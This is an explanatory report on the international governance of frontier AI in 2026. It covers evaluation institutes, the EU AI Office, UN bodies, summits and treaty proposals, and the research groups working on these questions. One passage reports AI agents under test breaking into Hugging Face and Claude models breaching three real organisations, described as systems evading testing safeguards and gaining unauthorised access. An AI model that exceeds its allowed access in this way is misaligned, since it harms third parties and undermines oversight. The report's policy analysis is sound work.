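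So a government can halt a frontier model, at least when the developer is within its reach. But Lutnick acted after the launch, through export law, and against one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order when Anthropic complied. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether an evaluator's findings had prompted it. Britain had tested the same models but had no comparable way to act on its findings.

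The peer who raised the matter wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay or block dangerous launches in the UK. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, prefers a separate regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). This would leave AISI free to do research. Narayan has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation. The best argument for his position is that companies may show more to scientists who cannot punish them, and that Britain has limited leverage over firms based in California. The argument is much weaker if companies can ignore what the scientists find.

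### What the European Union can demand

The EU imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, whichever country they come from. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models under the AI Act. Developers must document their models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, they must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. ITPro's *Reports* contrasts the European requirements with Britain's lighter approach.

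| | UK AISI | US review under the June order | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access? | The developer, unless the weights are public | The developer | The Commission, if documents do not settle whether a model complies or if it suspects systemic risk |
| What can officials demand? | Nothing | Nothing | Information, and access to the model, including source code |
| Which models are in scope? | Any frontier model it can obtain | Models with advanced cyber abilities, as judged by the NSA | General-purpose models on the EU market |
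| Can officials stop a release? | No | Not under this order, though the Commerce Department has used export controls | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| What is the maximum fine? | None | None | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These powers are much stronger than Britain's, but a developer can still launch a model without the AI Office's approval, and the developer does most of the testing. The law may also not cover a model that a company uses only for its own internal research, even though a loss of control could begin during that research. The office's best-known product so far is a code of practice from July 2025 that explains how developers can meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

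British evaluators may still learn more than the EU about a new model before launch, because companies invite them in early. But the EU can require companies to answer its questions, which matters most when a developer won't cooperate voluntarily. However, the EU's sanctions only work on companies that want to keep selling in Europe.

### Japan, Singapore and China

Japan's institute opened in February 2024 inside the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency. It coordinates work across ministries and has written guides on evaluating AI and on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It cannot compel companies to share their models. Singapore designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute, which also relies on companies' cooperation. It has led joint tests of how well models' safeguards work in different languages,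 which testing only in English would not show. It has also published advice on testing complete AI systems, with their tools and users, as well as the underlying models.

China's nearest equivalent of AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, which links existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It represents Chinese expertise abroad, while its member institutions do the technical research. The association isn't a regulator and cannot require companies to hand over their models.

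The Cyberspace Administration of China has more legal control over AI releases than British or American evaluators have. Companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public generally have to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. However, much of the assessment checks whether answers contain prohibited political or social content, and those checks do not measure whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Foreign governments see little of the results.

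### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, but not China. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network and its British and American member institutes have all dropped "safety" from their names.

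The network exists to improve the science of testing. It has no inspectors and cannot require anyone to hand over a model. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose a test that fits the question, draw out a model's full abilities, keep usable records and make results comparable.

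This guidance matters for any future agreement because two laboratories can test the same model and reach different conclusions if one gives it more time or better tools. If American and Japanese evaluators cannot reproduce each other's results, their governments will struggle to agree on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. However, the guidance mainly addresses independent evaluators and does not oblige governments to share their findings. Members of the network also have national interests. NIST (2026) said in February that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

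### Scientific reports, the UN and the OECD

Other international bodies examine published evidence about AI, not unreleased models. Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Foxxe Labs' *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 29 nations, the UN, the EU, the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies) and more than 100 experts among the contributors to the latest edition. The report assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. Its writers have no right to information that companies keep private.

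The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader scope. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, with a strictly scientific and non-political mandate, according to the United Nations' *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. It has 40 members from around the world. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, so the two scientific exercises share a leading figure. They also share much of their evidence.

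The panel released its preliminary assessment on 1 July 2026. The assessment covered AI's opportunities and effects on society as well as its risks, and concluded that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026). The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. According to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs described the preliminary report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, including those of countries that do not develop AI. Such a baseline is valuable to a foreign ministry with no AI specialists, but the ministry cannot use it to judge whether a particular model about to be released is safe.

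Governments discussed the assessment at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The same resolution set up this annual two-day meeting, where companies, scientists and campaigners take part alongside states. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) explains that the format does not allow treaty negotiations and that the UN gave the dialogue no new money from its regular budget. The paper argues that the dialogue can still bring in the 118 countries left out of existing international initiatives on AI governance. The next meeting will be in New York in May 2027.

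The OECD adopted legally non-binding principles for trustworthy AI in 2019. It also runs a reporting scheme that grew out of a G7 code for developers of advanced AI. Companies answer questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. It maintains a database of AI incidents that draws on news coverage. These efforts make it easier to compare companies' promises, but the OECD does not test whether the companies' answers are true.

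### Does the world need its own evaluators?

Gabriel Accascina, a former official at the UN Development Programme, criticized the UN in July 2026 for discussing AI's effects on society while having no presence where companies build and release frontier models. He wrote that there was "no multilateral body with technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work", and asked why only two countries should receive the assurance that testing gives. The Fable episode supported his complaint, because officials in Washington had decided who could use a model that mattered to people everywhere.

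His description fits every UN body working on AI. It fits Europe less well, because the AI Office acts for 27 countries, has technical staff and gained its enforcement powers a few weeks after he wrote. But the office protects the European market and has no duty to reassure countries outside the EU, such as Brazil or Indonesia.

Accascina proposed a small UN evaluation unit, built from existing assets such as the UN's International Computing Centre. The UN would invite AI companies to extend the voluntary agreements they already honour in London and Washington to this unit. The unit would have no more power to stop a release than AISI has, but it could share its findings with many more governments. He cites the IAEA, which also started with narrow powers, as a precedent.

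Linked national institutes may do the job better than a UN unit. They already have experienced staff, secure facilities and relationships with companies, all of which a UN unit would have to build. Secrecy is also a harder problem than it was for the IAEA. A nuclear inspector can measure enriched uranium without learning how to design a warhead, but someone testing an AI system for dangerous biological knowledge has to recognise a dangerous answer. Governments are unlikely to share that expertise with a team recruited from rival states, and companies would worry that their models might be stolen.

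This seems right as an argument about who should run the tests, at least for now. It is a weaker answer to Accascina's question about who benefits from them. Most countries do not belong to the network, and its members answer to their own governments. The American institute's record shows how quickly an institute can stop publishing its findings. A country outside the network would have to trust results it might never see, from governments with a commercial interest in the companies involved.

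Camelli and de Mooij suggest a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which would fall between the two approaches. Regulators and the UN scientific panel would develop it together, with shared risk categories, minimum transparency requirements and disclosure thresholds. National institutes could then keep doing the sensitive work while other countries received results they could compare. Camelli and de Mooij want governments to use the Global Dialogue to prepare the framework, but the dialogue cannot negotiate binding commitments, so states would have to agree on those elsewhere.

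## Are governments negotiating an international AI institution?

None of the initiatives that governments announced in autumn 2026 was a negotiation to create an international AI institution. At the UN General Assembly that September, 135 world leaders raised the risks of AI, compared with three in 2017, according to the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

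Leaders who issue a call ask for action, usually from others as well as themselves. A voluntary commitment is a promise to act that no court can enforce. In talks, officials exchange views or information without a mandate to write binding rules. In a treaty negotiation, governments instruct delegates to agree on a text that will bind the countries that ratify it. The IAEA was created this way. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, worked through a draft statute in early 1956, and a conference of 81 states approved the final text that October.

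| Event | Date | Class | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi | November 2023 to February 2026 | Voluntary commitment | Each declined to sign at one summit |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Dario Amodei | 12 September 2026 | Call | Heads of US companies supported it |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | 21 September 2026 | Call | Neither signed at launch |
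| Security Council briefing | 23 September 2026 | Talks | The US opposed a global regulator |
| US–China dialogue on AI | Announced 25 September 2026 | Talks | Both take part |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary commitment | US government and companies only |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | Voluntary commitment | Neither signed at launch |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI | 19 November 2026 | Voluntary commitment | Both, according to US officials |
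| Bridgetown summit | 23 November 2026 | Call | No known commitment from either |

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to study the risks together but did not agree to limit anything.

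Companies made the most specific promises of the summit series. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers, one of them Chinese, said they would publish safety frameworks and define the level of risk they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. However, each company sets its own level and judges for itself whether a model has reached it.

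France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025 and gave more attention to investment. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text included too little on national security and on how global governance would work in practice. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration of voluntary commitments that was mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

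The summits produced the International AI Safety Report, the network of national institutes and the companies' safety frameworks, but no permanent organisation. The series has no secretariat or budget, and each host chooses the agenda, so a government that wants to follow up on promises made at one summit may find that the next has a different focus.

### The incidents and warnings of 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made loss of control a more practical concern for politicians. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that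 its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right".

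Any company can invite evaluators in without asking its rivals, but coordinating the pace of development is much harder. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, and competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Companies would probably need governments to permit such an agreement and other governments to impose something similar on their own developers. This gives the executives a real reason to want international rules. The leading companies would also benefit if those rules slowed the ones behind them, so their support doesn't prove that a particular rule is good.

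The industry is also divided. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* contrasts the three executives with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who favoured continued rapid development. Views within Meta may also differ. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay" with handing society over to AI, and that researchers would have to depart from their default path.

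### The September call for an institution

Only one of the autumn's joint government statements, led by Norway and Finland, asked for a new international institution. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September. It refers to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. This description fits the summer's incidents, though the statement does not name OpenAI or Anthropic.

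The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

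The first demand depends on governments, because companies can promise to test their models but only a government can make testing mandatory. The call does not commit its signatories to passing such a law. A rule requiring tests before release also would not have prevented the summer's breaches, which happened during tests, unless it covered how securely companies run them. Shared incident reporting would at least let other developers learn from the breaches.

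The third demand is more ambitious, though "explore" commits nobody to creating the institution. The signatories don't explain whether it would send its own inspectors or only help states check one another. They also set no thresholds and don't say what states should do after meeting. OpenAI's 2023 proposal went further, because the agency it proposed could have inspected systems and restricted their release.

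Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed the call at launch, along with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Besides European countries such as Germany and Spain, the group included Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Another country may have joined by then, or Finland may have been counted twice because both its president and its prime minister signed. By 20 November, Gill put the total at 32 states and the Commission.

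The countries that have not signed matter more than the exact number that have. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc wrote. The signatories can apply their own laws to models sold in their countries, as the EU already does, but they cannot inspect a laboratory in California or Beijing without the host government's consent.

Two days after the call appeared, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. The briefing let governments question the executives and state their positions, but it was not a negotiation. Unlike an AI summit, the Council can make decisions that bind every UN member without a new treaty. In 2004 it ordered all states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could in theory do something similar for AI, but the United States, which opposed a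 global regulatory body at the September meeting, can veto any such order, as can China.

### What Washington accepts

President Trump prefers promises from companies to international rules. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) explains.

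The accord could still improve safety if the auditors are competent and the companies listen to them. But the companies hire the auditors, whereas a nuclear plant's operator does not hire the IAEA's inspectors. No other government has a role in the accord, so it gives Brazil or Japan no new way to check an American model.

In Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (SI), VOA reports. However, an Epoch Times article (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*) quotes him as saying that he and Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. Trump ruled out regulation that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", and he later told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

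These statements are less contradictory than they look. Trump seems willing to accept arrangements with China that reduce the risk of accidents or misunderstandings, as long as they do not slow American companies. A binding limit on frontier AI or a requirement to wait for foreign inspectors would slow those companies.

### Did the US–China dialogue meet?

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations before Trump and Xi met in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes those exchanges as candid and constructive. At the summit, the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing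 AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, set out the plan before he travelled to Shenzhen. The United States and China would try to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and open a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The channel would be useful even between governments that distrust each other. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick explanation could stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate.

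Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, so the exchange planned for that month took place at least between the presidents. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which drew on Chinese state media. The next day, Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Press accounts do not describe a separate session in which officials compared testing methods or opened the alert channel, so it's unclear whether the working dialogue has started.

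The military understanding is also hard to assess because, according to VOA, it was not in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent did not define a "major" operation or say what counts as involving a human. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target a machine has chosen is involved, but may not be exercising much judgement.

There is reason for caution about what will follow. The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not go on to meet regularly. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding seems to cover more military decisions, but both are statements of principle with no means of verification.

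Competition over chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent argued that America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for its laboratories to stay ahead. That view is hard to reconcile with a joint limit on development, because Washington would have to trust that Beijing was not using it to catch up.

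China says it favours international cooperation, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it hoped to base in Shanghai. It presented the organisation mainly as a way to share technology and coordinate national rules, and said little about inspecting frontier developers. China did not sign the September call or the Paris Call at launch. It may be more willing than the United States to endorse global governance, but there is little evidence that it would open its laboratories to foreign inspectors.

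### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and many by video. Six countries signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. So did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, also signed. Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, although Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier.

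The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is a voluntary commitment by its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The evaluations would cover cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

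Developers also promised to disclose what they know about their models' capabilities and risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules about who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The liability rules could matter a good deal, because a company that expects to pay for damage abroad has a financial reason to prevent it.

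The French presidency presented the Paris Call as the first declaration to unite companies' commitments behind a coordinated international response. That claim is somewhat overstated, since 16 companies had already made promises in Seoul in 2024, which the text itself mentions. The Paris Call asks more of governments than the Seoul promises did and adds a shared place to publish results. But it contains no shared risk limits, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks strong enforcement, Stanciuc reports. The French announcement gave no timetable for carrying out the promises and no penalties for breaking them, according to Libnanews (2026).

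The signatories agreed only to study an international mechanism for sharing information about incidents. This is less ambitious than the institution in the September call, which several of the same governments had signed. The more modest text was presumably easier for companies to accept, and support grew quickly. By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

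Macron has since suggested making agreement with the Paris principles a condition of market access. If governments did that, the principles would become mandatory for any company that wanted to sell to their citizens, and the United States would not need to sign them. The EU would be an obvious place to try this because it can already restrict models on its own market, though European businesses would object if they lost access to the best models.

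### Bridgetown and the developing countries

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk and to develop it within a year. He wants it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do this work alone.

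Before the summit, Gill said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," and described it as something that countries could use to build their own AI safety systems. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left military AI off the agenda. The summit's closing statement is a political appeal, and there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

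Common terms and test methods would be useful even if they were not binding. But a non-binding framework is less likely to provide the independent oversight that Guterres wants, because companies could refuse access to their models unless national law required it.

Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so he cannot see the plan through. According to Mediafax, he said he would advise his successor to pay special attention to controlling AI. One candidate for the post had already called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

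Developing countries came to Bridgetown with a different concern from the US government's. They have little influence over how companies build frontier AI but still face the consequences when it fails. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to incidents such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six. Models also perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, so governments in those regions may learn little from English tests about how a model will behave when their citizens use it.

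Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at the summit that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and said this should be "a condition of the sale". A country of fewer than 300,000 people has little bargaining power over a large AI company, which could stop selling there. A condition that dozens of countries adopted together would be harder to ignore.

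Developing countries want access to AI as well as protection from it. Participants proposed regional pools of advanced chips that several countries could share, and the summit's Call to Action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Guterres has also proposed a global fund to build AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the summit's statement named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung.

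These demands resemble the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but most developing countries have no frontier AI programme to give up in return. They can offer access to their markets, their votes at the UN and the legitimacy that comes from wide participation. It is uncertain whether the states and companies that would have to pay would consider that worth $3 billion.

### Could Britain broker an agreement at the G20?

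The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement in 2027, when Britain would hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Britain had not signed the September call, which might help it mediate or might just make its aims harder to read. On 9 November Burnham joined Macron's meeting by video, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute, and promised to put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions, Libnanews reports. Britain's aims at that point were to advance international standards and encourage uses of AI in areas such as cancer and dementia treatment. Those aims may fall well short of a binding agreement.

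The G20 has a better membership for this purpose than the September call because it includes the United States, China, India, Japan and the EU, which cover nearly all the governments that can regulate a frontier developer directly. But the group works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. In November, Japanese prime minister Sanae Takaichi supported more cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, so even some of Washington's closest partners may resist a single set of rules.

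G20 leaders can ask another body to work out the details of an agreement, as they did with corporate tax. The OECD ran the technical negotiations, the leaders endorsed a global minimum tax in 2021, and many countries then put it into their own law. In January 2025, Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. Burnham could follow the same route with AI standards, but a government could later reject that agreement too.

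### Is any binding text under negotiation?

None of the initiatives that governments launched in the autumn of 2026 includes negotiations on binding duties for the states or companies that develop frontier AI. Governments have already completed one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Its signatories include the United States, Britain and the EU. The convention requires its parties to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, but it excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. It sets no capability threshold and creates no inspectorate. A charter for China's proposed organisation could also bind its members, but under the plan Beijing has described, it would not limit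 what AI they build.

The Geneva discussions on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, are the closest thing to treaty negotiations. Delegates are working on elements of a possible agreement but have not settled whether it would be binding. Progress is slow because every delegation must consent. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, governments extended the talks to 2028. Guterres wants a ban and calls it "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to decide whom to kill. But even a complete ban on these weapons would not stop companies from training more powerful general-purpose models.

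## Which researchers and organisations work on international AI governance?

Governments are not negotiating limits on frontier AI, so people outside government do most of the detailed work on what an agreement could contain. This section covers organisations that have produced several publications, over at least two years, on agreements or institutions between states for frontier AI. That rule excludes groups that study only national regulation, safety teams inside AI companies, campaigns against autonomous weapons, and most nuclear institutes, which study AI mainly as a component of weapons systems. A few organisations that don't meet the rule are included because they are new or because they connect AI governance with nuclear arms control.

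### Research groups that design policy

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford probably has the broadest programme. The political scientist Robert Trager co-directs it. The initiative's *International AI Governance* names its main themes as sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and preventing war, and lists 22 publications from July 2023 to July 2026. In an early one, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager and his colleagues proposed an international body that would certify whether countries regulate AI properly but would not inspect companies itself.

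The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also began at Oxford, under Allan Dafoe, and became independent in 2021. Its researchers Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung helped write *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), which explains why governments can track and restrict large amounts of compute more easily than data or algorithms. Much of the later work on inspecting AI starts from that argument.

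Heim later joined the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s. A RAND physicist, Albert Latter, once calculated how a state could muffle a nuclear test, and some of RAND's AI researchers now study how a state might hide a data centre and how others might find it. Mauricio Baker, Heim and colleagues set out several overlapping ways to check compliance in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

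The Institute for Law and AI provides legal expertise, which the field needs because most proposals come from political scientists and technologists who have never drafted a treaty. Two of its researchers, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, reviewed existing proposals in 2023 and sorted them into seven models, ranging from scientific panels to bodies that enforce restrictions.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is unusual in having both a long-established nuclear policy programme and researchers on frontier AI. Scott Singer co-directs its China AI Initiative and, according to Carnegie, convenes Track II dialogues. In 2024 Carnegie and the Oxford group published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, on how the UN and a smaller group of experts could divide the work of assessing those risks. The paper was one of many contributions to the debate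 before the UN created its scientific panel a year later.

Other groups concentrate on the UN. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert founded in Geneva, briefs diplomats who have to follow AI alongside several other subjects. A small mission in Geneva may find a clear briefing before a vote more useful than a long research paper. A typical example of the institute's work is its series of comments on drafts of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states promised to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. New York University's Center on International Cooperation published the proposals by Camelli and de Mooij. The proposals call for six documents, including a paper on how to make the many existing institutions fit together, to be prepared over the first two Global Dialogues.

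The Future Society, a non-profit that Nicolas Miailhe co-founded in 2014, combines research with organising. In September 2025 it launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines with CeSIA and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that no one should permit, but no negotiation under way could meet that deadline.

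This part of the field is small enough that the same people often appear together. Researchers can easily build on one another's work, but ten papers recommending an agency are weaker evidence than they seem if their writers trained in the same two or three places. Company employees also contribute. Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind led *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which the Oxford group lists among its publications. He and his colleagues knew how a frontier developer works, which outsiders often don't, but their employer had a stake in what governments decided.

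### Treaty drafters and campaigners

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has gone furthest in drafting a possible treaty. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded its predecessor in 2000, and MIRI spent most of its history on the mathematics of making AI safe. Its leaders came to believe this research would not succeed in time, and MIRI now argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues on its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that cites precedents for its articles from earlier arms control agreements.

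Drafting an agreement is useful even to people who reject MIRI's estimate of the danger, because writing down who may enter which building, and after how much notice, exposes disagreements that a general call for "oversight" hides. But no government backs MIRI's draft.

MIRI also looks for signs that a deal is possible. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements from Chinese leaders, including Xi Jinping's call that year for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and for measures to prevent loss of control. The memo is useful evidence against the claim that Beijing refuses to discuss the subject. However, MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, and a leader can call for a global framework and still refuse to let foreigners inspect his country's laboratories.

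ControlAI, a campaign based in London, briefs lawmakers one at a time and asks them to support binding rules in public. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had done so, but Britain has neither passed such rules nor signed the September call. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and colleagues published *A Narrow Path* in 2024, a plan that would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years while states built institutions to manage it.

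The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has a broader agenda. It calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, although MIRI is older. FLI is best known for its open letters, including one in 2023 that asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. Its October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it.

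After the UN meetings of September 2026, FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), urged governments in *Statement* to immediately require licences both before companies develop AI systems and before they release them, make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also wanted countries to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets.

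All of those demands are for national laws, so a country could adopt them without waiting for the United States or China. This is probably a sensible tactic when no treaty is being negotiated. But a Norwegian ban on recursive self-improvement would not stop a company in California from doing it, so Aguirre's approach still depends on many countries acting together.

### Chinese organisations

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI in Beijing to work on AI safety and to explain Chinese thinking abroad and foreign thinking in China. Its report *State of AI Safety in China* and its English-language newsletter are among the best sources for foreigners who do not read Chinese policy documents. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* from the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai reported that Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, had warned about loss of control. Few Western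 journalists would have known who Zheng was or why his opinion mattered. The *Special Edition* also reported that Geoffrey Hinton had discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials.

Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance is more closely tied to the state. In the first issue of the centre's journal, the university's president wrote that the centre has "strong support from the Shanghai Municipal Government" (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026). He wanted the journal to help develop a Chinese approach to governance that could contribute to international debate. The centre is too new to meet the test of sustained work, but the Chinese government hopes to base its World AI Cooperation Organization in the same city, so the centre's ideas could reach the officials planning that body.

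The journal's opening article gives some sense of the debate inside China. Its author, Li Yan, works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-backed think tank in Beijing. She describes a large gap between the governance the world needs and what institutions provide. She wants states to start with the interests they share most widely and use "small cooperation" to build larger mechanisms. She also supports scientifically defined risk thresholds and "red lines". Her recommendations resemble those of many Western gradualists, though she puts more emphasis on the UN.

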